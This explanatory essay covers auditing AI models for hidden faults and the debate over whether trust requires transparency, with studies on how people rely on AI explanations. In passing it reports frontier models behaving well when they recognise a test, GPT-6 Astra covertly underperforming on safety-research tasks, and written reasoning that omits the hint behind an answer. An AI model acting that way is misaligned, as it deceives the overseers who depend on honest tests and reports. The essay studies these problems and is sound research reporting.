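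Outside testers usually give a model two copies of a credit application that differ only in the applicant's stated gender, then compare the ratings. Cyberey and colleagues left the gender unstated, steered the model's activations from "masculine" to "feminine" in small steps, and fitted a straight line to the ratings. A steep slope means that the model's internal representation of gender affects its ratings.

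For Llama 3.1 8B, the usual test found a difference of less than one percentage point, but steering suggested a substantial bias against men. To check whether this bias was real, the researchers ran another outside test, giving the applicants first names that are almost exclusively male or female. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model predicted bad credit for women than for men. A negative number means the model was harsher on men. The last column is instead the slope of the line, so its sign is easier to compare with the other columns than its size.

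| Model | Gender stated | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B (for finance) | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

Testing with names confirmed the steering result for Llama 3.1 and showed that the usual test had the direction of the bias wrong for the finance model. Steering found little bias in simulated college admissions and medical diagnosis, as did the other method.

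The auditors could detect the bias from outside once they tried names, but internal access was useful because it let them discover that the usual test had missed something. The effect was also much smaller with less strongly gendered names. Llama 3.1's difference fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 when the researchers included names that are more than 90% male or female. Steering may therefore overstate how much the bias would affect a typical group of applicants.

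The results for simulated criminal trials are harder to interpret. The models had to decide whether to convict a defendant from a single statement, written in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, the dialect changed the conviction rate by about 3 points, but steering toward "black" gave a sensitivity of about 20. When the researchers derived the steering vector from different texts, the figure fell to about 5. When they stated the speaker's race in the prompt, the model convicted black speakers about 15 points less often. The effect had the same direction with both steering vectors, but not in both outside tests. However, no further outside test confirmed the figure of 20, and steering can put a model into a state that no real defendant's words would produce.

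### An audit by queries alone

Outside testing looks strongest for models that make predictions from a table of facts. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang used records from a large trial of stroke treatments. They trained eight models to predict how patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value of a measurement such as blood pressure.

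GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could write code that submitted invented patients and received the model's predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

The audits also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to count, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was at the top of the list, which would help a person sorting through it. But on models with no planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem.

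Liu and Yang wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws. They already knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named them. So the study doesn't show how well either would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

Liu and Yang repeated the audit with full access to the parameters for only two neural networks. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched the networks' predictions almost equally well with the parameters (0.951, where 1 is a perfect match) and without them (0.947). This suggests the parameters weren't needed to describe what the networks compute. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison can't show whether the parameters help find faults.

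An earlier simulation, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), does compare fault-finding with and without access to a model's parameters. It used a network of 209 parameters trained on invented patients with brain hemorrhages. The training data left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the parameters and all three without them. The ability to run code mattered more. When GPT-6 Astra had the parameters but could not run code, it found the group in at most two of three runs and put the age limit in the wrong place.

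A hospital could therefore audit a model like this without asking the seller to disclose its parameters. The same approach is much less thorough for a language model. The stroke models take 25 inputs with known ranges, so an auditor can vary each one systematically, but nobody can test every possible conversation.

### From planted faults to real ones

Planted faults are useful because researchers know what a tool should find and can count what it misses. If a tool can't find a planted fault, an auditor shouldn't be reassured when it finds nothing. But a tool's success rate on planted faults is a poor guide to how often it would find real faults in the most advanced models, partly because planting a fault can change how easy it is to find.

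Testing on planted faults can bias the comparison toward either inside or outside tools. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training alters a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make a planted behavior easier to spot from inside than one that developed gradually. The outside tools may also have had an unfair advantage. Having the model continue a text worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, perhaps because they reproduced something like those documents. A real fault might not have been learned from such documents.

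Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a different method. The original versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from that of the model they were built on. Retraining repaired much of this. A tool that reads a network's intermediate guesses at the next word also tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that do poorly on Pando's simple rules are unlikely to work on harder, real cases. Some of the tools may have done poorly because the models were damaged.

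Whether looking inside a model helps also depends on the kind of fault. Wang and colleagues planted biases about race, gender and age in 163 models that answered medical questions. All three internal tools they tried helped an investigator find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find.

The models in both studies are also smaller than the most advanced ones, with about 2 billion parameters in Pando and 70 billion in AuditBench. Neither set reproduces an important difficulty with the most advanced models, which may recognize a test and behave well because of it. Internal access has already helped with this difficulty, since steering exposed bad behavior that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not shown in tests it could recognize. This single case is more relevant to frontier models than an average over many small ones, although it can't show how often such faults occur.

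Outside tests have also exposed faults in frontier models without necessarily explaining them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI said it had not found the exact cause.

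## Must a system be understood before trust in it is justified?

Auditors can find faults in a large AI model without fully understanding it, but they can't rule out every fault. A hospital or bank that wants to use the model has to decide whether it is justified in trusting a system nobody fully understands. Some philosophers hold that trust requires knowing how a system reaches its results, while others think a good track record is enough. They disagree partly about what "trust" means and partly about what past performance shows about new cases.

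### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can't sensibly discuss trust in a model without stating what they trust it to do. They call this expected behavior the contract. One contract might be that a model correctly classifies 95% of scans from a certain machine, and another that it treats men and women alike. A model is trustworthy under a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept the risk that it won't.

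Suppose a credit model is right only half the time. The lender then learns from an explanation that it is nearly always right about salaried applicants and nearly always wrong about the self-employed. The model hasn't changed, but the lender now knows when to rely on it. A table of past results for each group would have given the lender the same information, so this benefit doesn't always require examining the model's inner workings.

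Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, researchers can measure people's trust, make the model worse and measure again. If doctors trust a program because of its polished interface, they won't trust it less when its predictions get worse, which shows that their trust was unwarranted even if the original program was good.

Warranted trust can come from two sources. "Intrinsic" trust comes from understanding the model's actual reasoning and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning. A short decision tree about pneumonia gives little intrinsic trust to a patient who doesn't know which questions a doctor ought to ask. "Extrinsic" trust comes from outside evidence, such as test results, performance in use or an expert's opinion. People can trust a doctor intrinsically because the doctor cites good studies, or extrinsically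 because the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses.

On this account, understanding a system is one way to justify trust in it, but not the only way. However, extrinsic trust is really trust in the evaluation, so it is warranted only if the test cases resemble those the user will face.

### The argument that trust requires transparency

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires transparency. He distinguishes trust from reliance. Customers rely on a barista to make coffee quickly and correctly, but trust also makes a person vulnerable to betrayal. It therefore requires good reason to believe that the other party is competent and will act on one's behalf. Results can show competence, but whether the other party will act on one's behalf also depends on how and why it acts.

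Von Eschenbach's example is a broker who earns a client a good return by investing in coal and oil, knowing that the client is committed to fighting climate change. The client may still feel betrayed despite the profit. Von Eschenbach applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted some diseases better than simpler programs did, but its developers couldn't say how. In his view, people may call such a system reliable, but trust requires evidence about how it works, which they lack.

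One reply is that the broker's betrayal shows up in her results. A client who told her to avoid fossil fuels could check which shares she bought. Outside evidence also raised concerns about COMPAS, the reoffending score with the secret formula, which von Eschenbach discusses. Journalists at ProPublica compared scores with what defendants later did and reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Later analysts questioned their conclusion about racial bias, and von Eschenbach notes that secrecy still hides other serious concerns.

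His argument is more convincing for values that nobody thought to put in the contract. A client who knows how the broker thinks can predict what she will do in situations they haven't discussed. But an AI model may have nothing like a broker's loyalty. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, regards AI as a tool without moral agency, so questions about its good intentions don't arise and only its behavior matters.

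Von Eschenbach also requires less understanding than the phrase "necessary condition" suggests. He says a patient needs to understand the reasons for a particular decision, not the whole model. A patient can also trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who can presumably understand the explanations. He accepts that people can be justified in using a black box's output if they have good reason to trust the experts and organizations behind it. This brings him close to Jacovi and colleagues, who count expert opinion as a source of extrinsic trust. This chain of trust is weakest for large neural networks, because the technician may have only an unfaithful explanation.

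### The argument that reliability is enough

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially epistemically opaque" if human limitations prevent people from knowing everything relevant to justifying its result. Most scientific computing fits this description. If scientists had to check every step, they could rarely justify believing a computer's results.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, respond with a version of reliabilism, a theory they take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek's "computational reliabilism" says that a person is justified in believing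 a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They list four kinds of evidence that it is:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements.
- **Robustness.** They see whether models built in different ways agree. For example, one team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people.
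- **History.** They consider how often the method has succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Each kind of evidence must be reliable. A simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated is unreliable if it uses a faulty random-number generator. Durán and Formanek therefore expect researchers to give reasons for trusting their checks, but acknowledge they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

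Their account also fits simulations better than it fits neural networks. A programmer can check a simulation's code against the equations it is meant to implement. Nobody has written down what a trained network should compute at each step, so trust in it depends more on validation and history.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends the use of opaque machine learning where other methods can check it. In one of its examples, 11,482 volunteers searched Hubble telescope images for asteroid trails. A network trained on their answers then searched the archive and reported 2,487 new trails. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Almost a third remained unconfirmed, so the network's output alone was a weak basis for belief. The scientists could justify believing in the 1,701 because they had examined them independently.

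Doboszewski and Elder think some black boxes do need to be understood. Nearly all the main simulations of hot gas around the black hole at the center of our galaxy fail to match how its light varies, and researchers can't tell which assumptions to change. Opacity is a greater problem here because researchers need to repair a method that has failed.

Medicine provides a more familiar argument for reliabilism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilizes mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that opaque decisions are common in medicine. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) explains that he considers accuracy supported by evidence most important in medical AI. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning the "proof is in the pudding" argument. Relying on a plausible explanation can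 also do harm. Surgeons long removed more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a mistaken theory about how the disease spreads, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

Some authors therefore call a preference for interpretable medical AI over more accurate systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them. This is a sensible practical point, since an accurate program helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But it doesn't show that a doctor is unjustified in believing a well-tested black box.

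*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes a stronger objection to the comparison with drugs. People often assume that drug trial results will carry over to ordinary patients, but a model's performance can drop sharply even at another hospital in the same city.

### A model that moves to another hospital

Suppose that a diagnostic model is 95% accurate at Hospital A, and that Hospital B, which has older patients, wants to use it. These invented figures show what might happen:

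| Patients | Model's accuracy | Share of patients at A | Share of patients at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 97% | 90% | 40% |
| 70 and over | 77% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | | 95% | 85% |

Hospital A's record justifies believing that the model will be right about 95% of the time on patients like A's, but not that it will do as well at Hospital B. Shen describes extrapolating from one hospital to another as a common mistake with early medical models.

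If A has recorded its results by age, B can estimate the model's accuracy on its own patients as 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 77% = 85%. But if A tested 1,000 patients, only 100 were 70 or over, so the 77% figure could easily be 8 percentage points too high or too low. B should therefore expect an accuracy between 80% and 90%, if the model does equally well on patients of the same age at both hospitals.

The example also illustrates the generality problem, a difficulty for reliabilism. When the model diagnoses an 80-year-old at Hospital A, the process behind the diagnosis could be described as "using this model", which is 95% reliable, or "using this model on people aged 70 and over", which is 77% reliable. Whether the doctor's belief is justified may depend on which description is right. The overall record can't settle this, because someone has to suspect that age matters before checking reliability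 by age.

Some changes would not show up in a table of results by age. Suppose the model has learned to associate scans from A's portable machine with patients too ill to leave their beds. If B uses a portable machine for everybody, the model may rate healthy people as seriously ill. Someone who knew that the model relied on the type of machine could predict this problem before B used the model on any patients.

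Even then, they wouldn't know how accurate the model would be at B. To find out, B could run it on 200 of its own past cases where the correct diagnosis is known. A model with 95% accuracy would get about 190 right and one with 85% accuracy about 170, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. B would have to repeat the test as its patients and equipment changed.

Local testing can still miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might have been just as accurate at a second hospital, if that hospital also sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. Its record would support the contract "predict who will die under the usual treatment" but not "decide who can safely go home". An expert who couldn't see inside the model might have tested asthmatics separately, but only by guessing that something was wrong.

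### Is black-box testing "necessary and sufficient"?

Shen's full title claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while "black-box interaction is necessary and sufficient". Shen uses "black-box interaction" to mean unlimited black-box access to a model.

The argument for sufficiency depends on how Shen defines trustworthiness. A contract consists of tasks, the kind of data on which the model must perform them, and a standard for success. Shen's trustworthiness score is the probability that the model will meet this standard, given the available evidence about its behavior. Every task is something a person can measure by running the model, so anyone who can run it on any data can gather the evidence they need. Shen says the result follows from the definitions.

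The conclusion depends on those definitions. They exclude promises about how a model reaches its decisions, unless those can be restated as promises about its outputs. They also require suitable data. If Hospital B has no past cases with known diagnoses, running the model won't show whether its answers are right. For a language model, no feasible number of conversations can rule out a fault with a rare trigger. Shen grants that testing can take enormous effort in practice, but in these cases even that may not be enough.

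Despite the paper's broader title, Shen claims only that black-box interaction is necessary for "many real problems", and gives the example of programmers, who test complicated software even after reading the code. Shen also accepts that knowing how a model works inside can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. A reader of Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrests can see that it never uses income, without running it on anyone, so black-box interaction is not always necessary.

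Even for complex systems, the person who trusts a model need not be the one who runs it. Shen points out that heart patients gradually learn to trust their pacemakers. They can't feed a pacemaker any input they like, but they can check their pulse and rely on other people's tests. In most serious cases, justified trust seems to require that someone has observed how the system behaves under relevant conditions.

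Shen is more persuasive about what each kind of evidence can show. Researchers found that one image model used spoons to recognize chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict, without collecting any pictures, that the model will struggle with a jar of sauce and no spoon. But finding that the model relied on the sauce's color and texture would not have shown that it was accurate. Looking inside a complex model is often more useful for finding a reason to distrust it than for establishing that it works.

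### Human decisions are opaque too

People who demand transparency from AI may be asking more of it than they ask of each other. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) points out that people often misunderstand their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards. It quotes a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than an unshaven one. Few credit checkers would give an applicant's appearance as their reason for refusing a loan.

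Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of AI decisions, noting that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. But they object to standards that require a view of a system's internal processes, because no judge or official could provide such a view of their own brain. They prefer the kind of explanations people give each other, which treat a decision as the result of beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behavior the "intentional stance".

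Von Eschenbach partly agrees, because he thinks full knowledge of a friend's brain would not show whether the friend was trustworthy. He answers the charge of a double standard by arguing that people should judge the whole system, including the doctors and technicians who can give reasons in ordinary language. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

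Several differences between people and models support holding models to a stricter standard. A loan officer's bias against beards affects one branch, but a bank may use the same biased model in every branch. People also know from long experience how tired or prejudiced officials go wrong, but few would expect a spoon to mislead an image model. A language model can also easily produce reasons that sound human, but these often omit a hint in the prompt that determined its answer. It could therefore meet the standard set by human explanations without giving the true reason.

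Other differences favor the model. Shen notes that researchers can run a model repeatedly on the same input, which is hard to do with a person. They can also change one fact about a loan applicant and see whether the model's decision changes, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application.

The opacity of human judgment is also a reason to check people more carefully. Courts and public agencies already use committees, written reasons and appeals to limit the damage from one person's bad judgment. A fair test would compare officials who have these safeguards with a model that has its own tests and appeals. If the model then makes fewer and less harmful mistakes, its opacity is a weak reason to consider its predictions less credible than the officials'.

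### Reasons owed to the people affected

A decision can be reliable and still leave someone with a fair complaint. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed for two patients who need it, and a well-tested model predicts which of them is more likely to survive with treatment. The doctors may be justified in believing the prediction, but the patient who doesn't get the bed may still deserve to know why. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Zerilli and colleagues likewise say that transparency can be valuable both in itself, as a "right to know", and as a means of overturning a bad decision.

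This claim applies even if the model is accurate. The model might predict survival well because it uses patients' addresses, and people from poorer districts tend to die sooner. The hospital would then have to justify giving fewer beds to poor people, and the model's accuracy isn't a good enough reason. Patients can't demand a justification unless somebody finds out that addresses affect the result.

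The hospital might reply that it can give reasons without explaining the model's internal workings. It could say that it gives beds to the patients most likely to survive, list the facts the model receives, publish test results and offer an appeal. This would justify the policy, but it wouldn't explain why the model rated this patient below the other one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify a decision. But an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model actually rated the patient would give the patient a false reason.

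If the only model that can give better reasons is less accurate, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. The hospital has a duty to explain even if the law does not require it, but it has to weigh that duty against its duty to treat patients well.

Explanations are of limited use to people who can't act on them. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms accountable. One is that if nobody has the power to make an organization change, revealing its misconduct may only make the public more cynical. Transparency can also burden individuals with finding the relevant information, interpreting it and deciding what to do. An organization can conceal important facts by publishing so much material that nobody finds them. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of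 people, institutions and code, rather than the code alone.

A tenant might learn exactly which old debt lowered the score that landlords use to screen applicants. If the debt was recorded by mistake and the scoring company won't correct it, and every local landlord buys the same score, knowing the reason won't get the tenant an apartment. A tenant who can force the company to delete the error is better off, even without seeing the formula.

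## Do people rely on AI more wisely when they can see how it works?

Even a well-tested model can do harm if the person using it accepts its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether transparency helps by showing only some participants how a model works. The results look contradictory because the studies measure three different outcomes: how much people say they trust a model, how closely they follow its advice, and how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice. People who see explanations tend to report slightly more trust. The third outcome matters most, and the effect of explanations on it has ranged from harmful to helpful.

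### How to measure appropriate reliance

A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a model that is correct on 80 of 100 applications will make 80 correct decisions but catch none of the model's 20 mistakes. If an explanation makes officers follow the model more often, their accuracy may rise just because the model is more accurate than they are.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. About half simply counted how often people accepted wrong advice (overreliance) or rejected right advice (underreliance). The trouble with this method is that when a person and a model agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model at all. Most of the other studies asked people for an answer before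 and after they saw the advice, and looked at the cases where the first answer and the advice differed:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly switched |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly ignored the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly ignored the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly switched |

The top two rows show relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch when the advice is right and they are wrong. The bottom two show relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their answer when they are right and the advice is wrong. Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the model on 30 applications, and the model is right about 20 of them. If the officer switches on 15 of those 20, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the officer keeps the original answer on 6 of the other 10, relative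 self-reliance is 60%. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% and 0%, so only a person who can tell good advice from bad will do well on both.

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers don't necessarily show whether people rely on it appropriately, since a person can express high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

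### Stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies, chosen from 1,305 found in their search. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 4%. The rest of the variation in trust is related to other factors, including measurement error.

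Trust may also depend on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for estimating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how it worked, but they trusted it largely because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

The correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose one diagnostic program is right 95% of the time and another 55%, and adding an explanation raises patients' trust in each from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Both results would count as evidence that explanations build trust, even though the second group now puts more trust in a program that is barely better than a coin toss. To find out whether an explanation improved people's judgment, researchers have to check whether the answers people accepted were correct and whether the ones they rejected were wrong.

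### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, made this comparison in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a simple model:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

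Some people saw these numbers along with the prediction. Others saw only which inputs the model used and what it predicted. The researchers also made a version with eight inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again showed its numbers to only some people. With one exception, they used apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

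In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price. A comparison group estimated prices without a model. The last two apartments were unusual, and one had three bathrooms but only one bedroom and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it predicted about $1.5 million, which was far too high. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices one-tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the participants.

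Each standardized difference in the table is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Most of the figures can be calculated from the test statistics and group sizes that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Visible, two inputs vs. all other versions | 0.88 better | 0.98 better |
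| Stated confidence in the model | Visible, two inputs vs. hidden, eight inputs | 0.23 higher | 0.07 higher |
| Following the model on typical apartments | Visible, two inputs vs. hidden, eight inputs | No reliable difference (0.06) | No reliable difference (0.06) |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Visible vs. hidden | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse |

People who saw the short formula clearly understood the model better, since they could predict what it would do, but they didn't make better use of it. On typical apartments, the model was more accurate than its users, who would have done better to copy it. Those who saw the formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw a black box with eight inputs, although in the first experiment they said they were a little more confident in it.

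People found the visible version with eight inputs the hardest to predict, followed it least and made the least accurate estimates with it, though the difference in accuracy was small. In the first experiment, average errors in the final estimates differed by at most $16,000 between versions, or about 1% of the average price.

People who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the apartment with three bathrooms than people with the black box did. The researchers had expected them to notice the formula's mistake more easily. They suggest two reasons why this didn't happen. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. Also, people who could apply the formula arrived at a figure near $1.5 million themselves, which may have pulled their final estimate upward. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would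 allow for the strange layout, so they had a lower figure in mind.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, then revised them. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible model with two inputs and the hidden one with eight. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either. But this time, people who saw the numbers were no worse at catching the large errors, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

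In the fourth experiment, half of 800 people saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, by 0.37 and 0.35 on two odd apartments. With the warning, the differences fell to 0.00 and 0.16, neither of which was statistically significant. The warning also improved people's estimates overall. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the visible numbers had overloaded people. But the warning also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account, which may be the main reason it worked.

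These experiments used members of the public, who received a flat fee however well they did, and a model with an obvious weakness. They don't show that visible formulas are useless. The researchers could see from the formula that the model put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd apartments. The formula helped these experts look for the model's mistakes, although it hindered people trying to price an apartment.

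### Language models that show their reasoning

A chatbot's written reasoning is easier to read than a table of coefficients, but it doesn't always reflect what determined the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such reasoning helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. They asked high-school graduates to each judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Four of the eight answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

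Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their own figures don't support this for the full traces:

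| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 54% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 54% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 51% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from two others in the paper. With traces, people accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 0.645 × 0.419 / 0.5, or 54%, of the wrong ones. Traces therefore made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. The description "persuasive but not informative" fits the one-sided argument better, though even that raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

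People made exactly as many correct judgments with arguments for and against as with traces, but with the arguments they rejected more wrong answers and accepted fewer right ones. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, people with traces would accept about 75 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones out of 1,000 than people with arguments for and against. Traces would then be better unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

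The groups were small, so each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise with traces is less likely to be, but each person made several judgments, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The paper's later analyses give some support to both sides. People who said they couldn't solve a problem, and so most needed help, did best with traces. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 56.7% for two-sided arguments and 46.7% for the answer alone. But the paper's figures imply that people who said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When people called the two-sided arguments helpful, they accepted only about 45% of wrong answers.

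This comparison is weakened by the fact that participants rated the explanation after judging the answer. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. But the comparison still suggests that feeling you understand an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Participants most often said that the one-sided arguments explained the AI's reasoning, even though a different model had written them afterwards, and least often said this of the traces the AI had actually produced.

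### Mistakes that readers overlook

Readers may also fail to notice when the reasoning itself is faulty. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable and the reasons it gave. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

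| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to spot. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step isn't visible in the text, so the reader has to think of it themselves. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unedited reasoning that Park and colleagues examined from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious. But a chain of thought has the same kind of fault when it leaves out the hint that led to its answer.

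People adjusted their trust to the errors they saw. Those who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those whose explanation had none (averages of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who spotted one gave it an average of 1.99. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement with the AI's verdict (0.82). Because these were moral questions, people could agree with a verdict based on their own values without examining the argument.

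The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, making some confident ("it is evident that"), some neutral and some cautious ("might", "perhaps"). People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the cautious ones. Average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording, so a survey of trust would not have shown the effect. The error-report percentages seem to include explanations that had no errors, because the average for the faulty ones alone would be about 58%. The lower rate for confident explanations may therefore partly reflect fewer false alarms, not only more missed errors.

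### Do experts do better?

Most of this evidence comes from novices. They took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, often doing tasks unrelated to anything they knew. A doctor might make better use of an explanation than a member of the public, or might be too confident to read it.

The professionals who build models also misread explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted SHAP and the additive models in InterpretML too much and misused them. This is worrying because data scientists are best placed to understand what such tools measure, and other people rely on data scientists to check a model before anyone uses it.

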